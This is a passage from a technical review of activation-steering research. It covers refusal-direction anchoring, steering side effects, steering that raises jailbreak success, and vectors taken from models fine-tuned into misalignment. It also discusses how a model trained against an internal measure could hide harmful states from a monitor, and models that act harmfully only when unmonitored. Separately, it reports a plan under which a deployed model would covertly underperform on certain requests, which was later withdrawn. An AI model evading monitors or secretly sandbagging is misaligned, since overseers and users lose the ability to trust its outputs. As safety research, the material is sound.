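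The defence also fails for some traits and models. On Qwen3-4B, at the same strength, it cut the pirate speech score from 95.2 to 2.5 but the hallucination score only from 99.2 to 98.5. For hallucination, the training signal already pointed away from the trait's vector before any steering, so there was nothing to reverse. A developer can measure this signal with little compute before training, but a reversed signal does not guarantee a large drop in the trait. On Qwen2.5-7B, the signal for hallucination reversed strongly, but the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

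In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method also changes how models respond to harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that induce hallucination or sycophancy, which raised each trait to between 89% and 100%. The table compares results without steering to results at a steering strength of 3.

| | Trait remaining with steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
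|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | about 20% | about 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | about 48% | about 48% |

The hallucination vector did far more to preserve refusal than to prevent hallucination. This is probably because training on invented answers teaches a model to answer everything, including harmful requests, and the vector supplies that willingness, so the weights don't have to learn it. For sycophancy, the effects were small, and their direction varied between safety tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with the unsafe questions in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, although the attack success rate in the table did not change. Each figure comes from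 a single training run, so the small differences may be noise. The large ones still show that a model's safety can change while its MMLU score stays stable.

Instead of a vector, a developer can add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, during training and then remove it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then freeze it and attach it while the model learns its task. In one of their nine experiments, they trained the model on reckless recommendations about extreme sports, written in French, so that it would learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. Averaged over all nine experiments, one version of the adapters kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say how large the advantage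 is.

### Anchoring the refusal direction

Preventative steering needs a vector for each trait the model might learn from the data. A developer who only wants to keep a model's existing safety can instead try to hold the refusal direction in place. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, and re-extracted the refusal direction as training went on. The direction rotated strongly in the deeper layers of all three models, and the largest change came in the first pass through the data.

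Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + α L_projection

L_projection = sum of |p − p₀| over all layers and all answer tokens, averaged over the training examples

Here p is the projection of a token's activation onto the original refusal direction, and p₀ is its value before fine-tuning. If the projection moves from 3.6 to 4.1, the penalty for that token and layer is 0.5. ProCon constrains only this projection at each token and layer, so the rest of the activation can change as the model learns the task. Circuit-breaker training instead uses a retain loss that keeps the whole activation near its original value.

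Du and colleagues introduced the penalty to reduce rotation, but it acts on shift, which is only loosely connected to rotation. In the rotation example above, both averages keep their projections, 8.6 and 3.6, so the penalty on them would be zero despite the 45-degree turn. Ordinary training data also contain few harmful requests, so the penalty hardly constrains the activations for those requests, which are needed to define the direction. In practice, ProCon still brought the cosines closer to 1 in all three models. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the training data, which extends the penalty to harmful requests, brought them even closer.

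A weak penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) left task scores intact but gave limited protection, while a strong one (1 or 2) protected better but interfered with learning. Since most of the rotation came early, Du and colleagues applied the strong penalty only during a warm-up and then trained normally. The warm-up took about four passes through the data for the Llama models and about sixteen for Qwen2. With the safety examples, both needed about half as many. Grant and colleagues likewise found that preventative steering affects the training signal most at the start.

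The table gives the average attack success rate over six sets of attacks, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1%, 41.6% | 5.7%, 73.6% | 18.9%, 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2%, 66.0% | 71.3%, 76.6% | 69.1%, 75.0% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8%, 66.2% | 62.7%, 76.4% | 36.3%, 74.8% |
| Strong penalty in a warm-up | 20.5%, 66.4% | 37.9%, 77.0% | 33.5%, 75.6% |
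| Warm-up and safety examples | 12.9%, 67.0% | 9.2%, 76.2% | 17.6%, 76.0% |

The full method removed most of the damage to safety while barely reducing task performance. How much the penalty contributed is less clear. On Llama-2, the safety examples alone lowered the attack success rate only to 35.3%, so the penalty clearly helped. Du and colleagues did not run that comparison on Llama-3, where the penalty alone helped least. SWAT, a rival method that directs more of the learning to parts of the network less important for safety, reached an attack success rate of 11.0% on Llama-3 with the same examples. The tests also didn't measure over-refusal, a common side effect of training on refusals.

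ProCon worked less well when the training data contained harmful examples. When Llama-2's training set included 100 examples of compliance with malicious requests, the weak penalty lowered attack success only from 67.1% to 56.0%. The warm-up lowered it to 39.8%, and the warm-up with safety examples lowered it to 15.2%.

### A preserved direction preserves good and bad habits

Du and colleagues see their results as evidence that rotation is one cause of lost safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, give reason to doubt that keeping the direction in place is the right goal. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, a technique called replay, and used them in one of two ways. Answer replay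 trained the model to write the supplied answers, which were refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones. Score replay trained it to reproduce the original model's next-token scores on the same examples.

| | Cosine with the original refusal direction | Attack success | Over-refusal on hard OR-Bench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 1 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| No replay | 0.74 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
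| Answer replay | 0.72 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Score replay | 0.98 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 0.89 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Answer replay | 0.83 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Score replay | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |

On Mistral, the refusal direction rotated about equally far without replay and with answer replay, but the model trained without replay complied with 70% of harmful requests and the one trained with answer replay complied with 1%. The cosine measures how much the direction changed, not whether the change was for the better. Score replay kept the direction almost fixed, but Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still tended to refuse harmless ones.

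This makes ProCon's success easier to interpret. The Llama models in that study were already fairly safe, so staying close to the original was a good aim. For a model like Mistral-7B, a developer would want refusal to change.

### Floors during training

ProCon penalises a projection that moves in either direction. A training-time floor penalises only a fall below a threshold. The coherent-English floor in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* is of this kind. The paper trains a small adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a rare trigger. The loss has three terms:

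L = L_text + L_behaviour + 10 L_floor

L_behaviour = ReLU(0.2 − cosine with the hidden behaviour's direction)

L_floor = ReLU(τ − cosine with the coherent-English direction)

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the text of a self-report. The second term pulls activations toward the hidden behaviour, and by itself it can make the model carry out the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by replying in French. The floor prevents this. If τ is 0.3 and the cosine falls to 0.1, the floor adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the loss; above 0.3 it adds nothing. Removing any of the three terms made the self-reports collapse. The researchers tried steering at run time on one dataset, but it didn't achieve the same effect.

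The researchers extracted the coherent-English direction once, from the base model, and reused it for every fine-tuned version. The adapter detected all seven hidden behaviours they tested, so the direction seems to have still worked well enough after fine-tuning. However, it only has to keep the output readable, which is easier than what a refusal direction has to do.

### Training against the measure

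The objection that a model could satisfy the rerouting loss by disguising its harmful states applies to any penalty on an internal measure, especially when the rest of the loss rewards the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model is rewarded for cheating on tests and penalised whenever its projection onto a cheating direction exceeds 4. If it can cheat just as well with the relevant information stored along a perpendicular direction, training can move the information there, which keeps the reward and avoids the penalty. ProCon's usual setting is safer in this respect because training on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue doesn't reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that fine-tuning can bring back a suppressed behaviour while leaving the edit that suppressed it almost intact, which is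 evidence that an internal measure can fail to track behaviour.

A developer who trains against a direction also can't use it as an independent check. If the same direction is later used as a monitor, a good reading may be due only to the training penalty. Behavioural tests, or a second measure not used in training, would be more informative.

### Whether to extract the reference again

The obvious remedy for a stale reference is to compute a new one from the fine-tuned model, which usually takes few examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested 36 datasets and found that, for most of them, a direction computed from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering to permanent weight edits partly because an operator can recompute the vector after fine-tuning.

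Re-extraction corrects for rotation if a single direction still controls the behaviour, which may not be true after fine-tuning. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test, ablating the refusal direction removed 69% of refusals in the original Llama-3-8B, but after answer replay, ablating the newly extracted direction removed only 6%. The new direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but refusal now depended mostly on something else, perhaps a different layer or several directions at once. Steering along the new direction would therefore have little effect, even though the reference was up to date.

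Re-extraction also means that the reference no longer describes a state the developer trusted. In the shift example, the new direction is identical to the old one, but a developer who recalibrates on the fine-tuned model will record 3.6 as the normal projection for a harmful request, which was the value for a harmless request before fine-tuning. The developer could detect this damage only by keeping the old reference. A floor that keeps a model near its usual Assistant state has the same problem if the operator recomputes that state after the model's character has changed.

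The old reference sometimes remains the better one. The honesty direction that Herbster and colleagues took from an aligned model still corrected a version later trained on bad financial advice, and they suggest that a direction from a trusted checkpoint can be used on later, untrusted ones. A developer can keep both references, using the old one to measure how far the model has moved and the new one to steer if tests show that it works better. Both uses still require behavioural tests after each round of training, which Glass and colleagues also recommend.

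## What steering costs in capability and safety

Steering toward a reference can harm a model even when the reference is accurate and up to date. An edit meant to change one behaviour also changes the activations that later layers use for everything else. The model may reason less well, change in unintended ways, or refuse fewer harmful requests.

### How an edit does damage

As with RMU, a strong push can take activations outside the range that later layers learned to process. Cao and colleagues varied the strength of a harmful vector on Qwen3.5-27B. The average coherence score of the answers fell from 94 out of 100 at a strength of 1 to 4 at a strength of 5. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. The model had stopped making sense at 5, so counting only harmful answers might make that setting look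 safe.

Steering can also change an activation's length, or norm. Before each attention and MLP step, a transformer rescales the activation to a roughly standard length. (The formulas in the first section omit this rescaling.) Suppose an operator adds 12 times the direction (0, 0, 1) to the activation (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The result, (3, 4, 12), has length 13. Rescaling it to length 5 gives about (1.2, 1.5, 4.6). The first two numbers reach the next step at 38% of their original size, even though the operator didn't edit them.

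### Rotating instead of adding

Rotation changes an activation's direction and keeps its length. The operator chooses two perpendicular directions, and the edit turns the part of the activation that lies in their plane. Dang and Ngo rotate activations only in layers where the average projections of harmful and harmless requests have opposite signs. They would edit a layer with averages of 3 and −2, for example, but not one with averages of 5 and 2. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two kinds of request overlapped in the early layers and separated clearly in the middle ones.

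The tests steered eight small models away from refusal, so a stronger effect meant a less safe model, but the ability scores still measure how much each edit damaged the model. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems was 88% without steering, 0% with addition and 88% with the new method. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 70%, 0% and 69%. With the new method, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, stayed below the chosen limit at every angle on all eight models. With an older rotation method, it often exceeded the limit, particularly on the smallest models.

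The older method's formula, as Dang and Ngo write it, preserves the norm, although they attribute the method's failures to a change in norm. The formula replaces the part of the activation in the plane with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle. With a target angle of 0, for example, (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both become (5, 0). Their length is still 5, but they can no longer be told apart within the plane. A true rotation by 90 degrees turns them into (−4, 3) and (−3, −4), which are as far apart as before. The new method may therefore do less damage because it preserves differences between activations and edits fewer layers.

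The comparison with addition, which does change norms, is doubtful for another reason. The paper reports exactly the same attack success rate for addition and the older rotation on all eight models, which two different operations would be unlikely to produce. Changing norms can do harm because of how transformers work, but these results don't show how much of the damage it causes.

### Keeping attention on the right tokens

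Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. Many small units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key for every earlier token. It scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of the query and that token's key, then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%.

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied steering that adds a vector to the queries. Suppose an important token has the key (2, 0), an unimportant one has the key (0, 1), and the query is (1, 0). Ignoring a constant scaling factor, the scores are 2 and 0, which give the important token 88% of the attention. Adding 2 × (0, 1) changes the query to (1, 2), which makes both scores 2, so each token gets half the attention.

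In real models with contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens usually received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from those tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more of it. One steered model's response stated that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

Preventing every change in attention is no solution, because query steering works only by changing attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the main directions along which keys vary, most of the steering effect disappeared too. Their method, steering via key-orthogonal projections (SKOP), is more selective:

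1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and find the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of each head's attention.
2. Subtract the keys of the other tokens from the keys of these important ones, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the differences.
3. Remove the steering vector's component along those directions, but only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the scores most.

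In the example, the difference between the keys is (2, −1). Removing the steering vector's component along that difference changes the vector from (0, 1) to (0.4, 0.8). The steered query is (1.8, 1.6), the scores are 3.6 and 1.6, and the important token still gets 88% of the attention. With more tokens, the vector can still move attention from one important token to another. Luo and colleagues suspect that this causes most of the remaining steering effect, but haven't tested it directly.

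The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored the first two traits from 1 to 4, and the other figures are percentages.

| | No steering | Addition to the residual stream | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.49 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 2.79 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthful, informative answers | 46.1 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
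| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 27.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 14.0 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and most of the ability that plain query steering lost. The researchers chose each method's strength to maximise the trait and used the same strength in the ability tests, so the other methods' losses were larger than necessary. A careful operator would probably accept a weaker effect to preserve more ability.

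The advantage also held in long texts. With 16,000 tokens of context, the unsteered model found a hidden fact 97.8% of the time, compared with 72.6% under query steering and 88.2% under SKOP. That test used one model and a single formatting instruction. SKOP also doesn't transfer directly to the residual stream, where most of the techniques described so far act. A vector added there changes the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, so no single term captures its effect on attention.

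A multiple-choice test can miss damage to written answers, as the table shows. SKOP lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points on ARC, a multiple-choice test, but by 8.6 points on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. In Dang and Ngo's tests of Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU accuracy was 68% with addition and 64% without steering, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93% to 81%. Longer answers give a model more chances to make mistakes, so an operator who reports only an MMLU score hasn't shown that a steered model still writes well.

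### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ability tests also reveal little about changes in manner, such as a model becoming less willing to admit uncertainty. Ong, Sim and colleagues measured such changes systematically in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026). They listed 67 behaviours, including concision, initiative and refusal, and computed a difference-of-means direction for each on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only the directions that reliably changed the intended behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 respectively.

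For every direction, they found the range of strengths at which the text didn't degenerate. They then generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths within that range, which came to about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. The size of the effect is the slope of the score against the strength, multiplied by the width of the range. If a score rises by 0.05 for each unit of strength and the range is 4 units wide, the effect is 0.2.

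Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest on Gemma-3-4B exceeded a full point. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the effects didn't come from disturbing the model in general. Some directions had far fewer side effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering detection of harmful intent changed nine.

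Many of the thirty side effects overlap. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation, ranging from a model that explains more, takes more initiative and offers more guidance to one that is terse. Many of the side effects therefore describe the same change in how expansive the model is. Answer length explains at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern involves more than word count. About half of the significant effects remain after removing the pattern.

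The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second language model agreed closely with the first, but human raters who didn't know how each answer was produced reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours. The study establishes that steering changes the answers in ways that language models can detect, but it is less certain how much of this a person would notice.

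### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues found that the raw cosine between two steering directions, a common shortcut for predicting side effects, explained at most 19% of the variation in those effects. The best of several refinements explained at most 23%. A low cosine between the directions for concision and refusal is therefore only weak evidence that steering for concision will leave refusal unchanged.

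The cosine between two directions predicts side effects poorly, partly because it is the same whichever direction is steered, while the side effects can differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs, and a symmetric measure must get one effect in each of these pairs wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other 74% to 82% agreed in sign and the cosine still predicted poorly.

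The study's own forecast follows the vector through the network. From about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model, the researchers fitted a linear map W that predicts the activation four or five layers after the edit. They also trained a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering along v is:

predicted effect = (W v) · r

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), and between the two layers the model keeps the first number and replaces the second with half the first number minus the second, which is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The vector is then (0.6, −0.5) when it reaches the later layer. If the probe for some behaviour is (0, 2), its dot product with this vector is −1, so the predicted effect is to suppress the behaviour. The dot product of the probe with the original v is 1.6, which would predict the opposite effect.

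The forecast got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the effects it ranked in the largest tenth, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting size. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, well below the 0.79 to 0.91 for repeated measurements. Some behaviours change easily whatever one steers. Knowing which behaviours these are was a better way to identify the largest effects than using the forecast, but it requires earlier steering experiments.

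Replacing the fitted map with the real change in activations barely improved the forecast, so most of the error seems to come from the probes. An operator could use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but it can't replace the tests because its sign is wrong in at least a fifth of the flagged cases.

### Unrelated traits and refusal

The side effect that matters most for safety is that steering can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026) on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They added vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and awareness of being an AI, and gave the models 100 harmful requests, either plainly or inside simple jailbreak templates.

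Steering alone usually moved the attack success rate by less than 15 points. Combined with the templates, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. In the most striking example, Qwen2.5-14B answered 4% of plain harmful requests without steering and 42% with the self-awareness vector. Adding a template raised this to 80%.

A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect attack success. Steering toward sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful. Some of the apparent safety gains were over-refusal. For example, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered attack success but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

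On five of the six models, the cosine between a trait's vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on one type of attack. It explained only 2% on the smallest model. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, but correlations as strong as those on the five models are unlikely to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it, which should have eliminated most of the effect if that component was the main cause. The average change in attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% on the larger models, and by 11% on the smallest. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the missing component. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore seems to be more a warning sign than the main cause.

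In the three models Ong and colleagues tested, they found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Li and colleagues got a different result, and since both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies built their vectors differently, though, and Ong and colleagues scored answers to mostly harmless or borderline prompts, while Li and colleagues counted successful attacks. High similarity to the refusal direction is a good reason to investigate a vector, but a vector may be unsafe even if its similarity is low.

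### Removing the safety cost

Two members of the same team replied to their own finding in August 2026. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) argue that most of the safety cost comes from a part of the vector that contributes little to the intended trait. Their method, CAST, learns which direction to remove instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction:

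v_new = v − (r · v) r

Training adjusts only r, a direction of length one, to restore the probability of words that begin a refusal on harmful requests, subject to two limits. On prompts that bring out the trait, the steered model's answers must stay close to those under the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests must not rise. Training raises a limit's weight when r violates it and lowers the weight when there is room to spare, so nobody has to set them by hand.

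The vectors tested were for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table lists attack success rates over seven settings, first the average and then the rate for the worst combination of trait and attack.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5%, 43.5% | 9.0%, 20.6% | 1.5%, 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0%, 63.5% | 26.8%, 59.5% | 12.5%, 51.2% |
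| Refusal direction removed | 33.6%, 61.4% | 18.8%, 35.9% | 10.8%, 51.4% |
| CAST | 15.7%, 29.5% | 7.5%, 20.3% | 2.3%, 8.3% |

CAST removed nearly all of the added risk, including under three kinds of attack not used in training. The corrected vectors had 105% of the original vectors' effect on the trait on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, false refusals rose by at most about four points compared with the original vectors.

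These are good results, but they don't quite show that a vector consists of a useful part and a harmful part. Removing a harmful part should return the attack success rate to its unsteered level, but on Qwen2.5-7B the average fell nearly nine points below that. The training rewards refusal beyond the original level, so CAST seems to add some safety as well as prevent the loss. In one test on Llama, dropping the two limits raised false refusals by 50 points and reversed the effect on the trait.

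For their main tests, Li and Kasneci chose three traits that are particularly easy to steer, and the attackers did not try to exploit the corrected vectors specifically. Each new vector also needs its own training run. This takes little compute compared with retraining a model, but it is less convenient than computing a direction from a few examples.

### Vectors taken from a misbehaving model

The vectors in those tests represented traits that someone might want to change for harmless reasons. The vectors from Cao and colleagues, introduced in the section on fine-tuning, come from a more dangerous source, the shift in activations caused by training on insecure code. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

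| | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

On every model, steering did more harm than the fine-tuning that supplied the vector, partly because the edit tripled the shift. The steered models were also less likely than the fine-tuned ones to write unrequested code, so their harmful answers were more relevant to the question.

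Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations also made Qwen3.5-27B less safe, while vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect. Cao and colleagues therefore don't conclude that steering is inherently unsafe. The risk depends on the vector's source, which an operator who downloads someone else's vector may not know.

They call the result emergent misalignment, but their main benchmarks consist of direct requests for harm. Earlier work used the term for models that volunteer harmful views in reply to open questions, sometimes while still refusing direct requests. The results show that a vector from one narrow subject can stop the model from refusing harmful requests about many others, but they are only weak evidence that the model has acquired a generally malicious character.

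### The Claude Fable 5 episode

The experiments above reduced the models' abilities by accident, but in June 2026 Anthropic considered steering as one way to do so deliberately. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for several high-risk subjects. When a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, the user would see that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, was answering instead.

According to a passage from the original system card quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, but less effectively and without telling the user. Possible methods included prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

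AI researchers objected within hours. Critics thought a tool should either do the job or make clear that it won't (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, whose book on reinforcement learning is cited earlier, called the policy "appalling". By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, by Willison (2026), reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it hid the safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it sooner, with very few false positives. The company now calls this "the wrong tradeoff".

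The 11 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) replaced the hidden limits with the fallback already used for other subjects. Anthropic's apps send the request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose an automatic fallback instead.

The revised card describes the abandoned safeguards only as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress. The launched version did not increase signs of distress. Anthropic doesn't identify the method behind either version, so the episode is not evidence that either used steering vectors or that steering vectors caused the failures.

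The method would have made little difference to users. Someone who gets a poor answer from a secretly weakened model can't tell whether the question was hard, the model made an ordinary mistake, or a classifier misclassified the request. With a visible fallback, a wrongly flagged user at least knows to rephrase the request or use another model.

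## Whether matching the reference means behaving safely

The problems described so far arise when an edit changes more of the activation than it should. An edit can also do too little, so that the activation matches its reference exactly but the model still behaves harmfully. Such a match counts as spoofed even if no one intended it.

### What a projection leaves free

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and an operator keeps its projection onto a safe direction, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), at or above 4. The activations (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 6) both have a projection of 5, so the operator changes neither. If the later layers use the third number to write a harmful answer, only the first activation is safe. The angel and the demon on the Assistant Axis also differed in a way that the projection doesn't measure.

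Stricter measures distinguish the two activations. The cosine with v is 1 for the first and 0.64 for the second, and their distances from a safe prototype at (3, 4, 0) are 0 and 6.

Distance helps much less in a real model. Suppose each of the 1,600 numbers in a GPT-2-XL activation varies independently around the safe prototype with a standard deviation of 1. A safe activation is typically √1600 = 40 away from the prototype. Harmful content that adds 6 in one direction raises the typical distance only to √(1600 + 36), or about 40.4, and roughly a quarter of safe activations are at least that far away. Measuring each direction relative to its normal variation would help only if the harmful content lies in directions where safe activations hardly vary.

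The geometry shows that spoofing is possible. How often it happens depends on what the direction represents, whether it represents the same thing in a new context, and whether the model can produce the same behaviour in other ways.

### One vector for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports two experiments on whether a direction has a fixed meaning. In the first, Hewitt used gradient descent to find one direction and four strengths. At each strength, adding the direction steered the model toward a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not toward the other three. In the second, Hewitt found two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task, but whose sum steered it toward a third, unrelated task.

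These results contradict the common assumptions that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

An MLP could easily produce the first result. Suppose one neuron promotes caution in proportion to how far the projection exceeds 2, and another suppresses it twice as strongly once the projection exceeds 4. At a projection of 4, the net effect is +2. At 6 it is 4 − 4 = 0, and at 7 it is 5 − 6 = −1. An activation at 7 satisfies a floor of 4 but makes the model less cautious. A reference therefore needs both a direction and the range of projections over which someone has tested its effect. A floor combined with a cap would keep activations inside that range. Rules with distant targets, such as the honesty correction that aimed 36 standard deviations past the honest mean, need testing at the strength they use.

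Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so the experiments show that they exist, not that an ordinary difference of means often behaves this way. Hewitt anticipates and rejects the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural, noting that they steer better than averages do and that an average of activations is itself an odd object. These points don't establish how common the problem is, which matters most to an operator who computes a direction from examples. The existence of such vectors is already a concern for a developer who trains a model against a reference, because gradient descent can find unusual directions that no one would find by averaging.

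### Evidence that directions often work

Hewitt accepts that adding vectors and reading linear probes both work well in many cases, and that some directions may be linear. Recent work by Wang, Hsu and colleagues supports this. They found that the direction GPT-6 Astra used to improve a small model's mathematics worked better when it came from short synthetic examples than from the model's own output, so a direction can be useful on text very different from the text it came from.

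A steering vector can generalise from a single example. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* used models fine-tuned to choose harmful options only in scenarios described as unmonitored. A vector optimised on one prompt led the models to choose harmful options in monitored scenarios too.

Whether steering will succeed is partly predictable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the activation differences between paired examples point in similar directions and the two sets of activations are well separated. If one pair differs by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), the average difference points halfway between them and represents neither very well. An operator can check both conditions before steering the model.

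Successful steering doesn't prove that the vector represents the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Across four steering methods and five layers, the feature matching the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The vectors may work some other way, but the result may also reflect the choice of SAE, since SAEs trained on the same model can learn considerably different features.

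*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets a more practical standard. If a direction reliably controls a behaviour, adding it should produce the behaviour and removing it should suppress the behaviour. Many vectors in use have passed only the first test.

Whether matching a reference makes a model behave safely also depends on which behaviour the reference was built from. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same vectors at the same strengths while four open-weight models either answered questionnaires about risk or carried out tasks that involved taking risks. They compared nine ways of extracting a vector and found that the directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behaviour in the tasks. A reference built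 from a model's descriptions of itself as careful could therefore make the model describe itself as more careful without making it take fewer risks.

### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

A reference can also mean something different in another language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine similarity of 0.886, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between Swahili and English.

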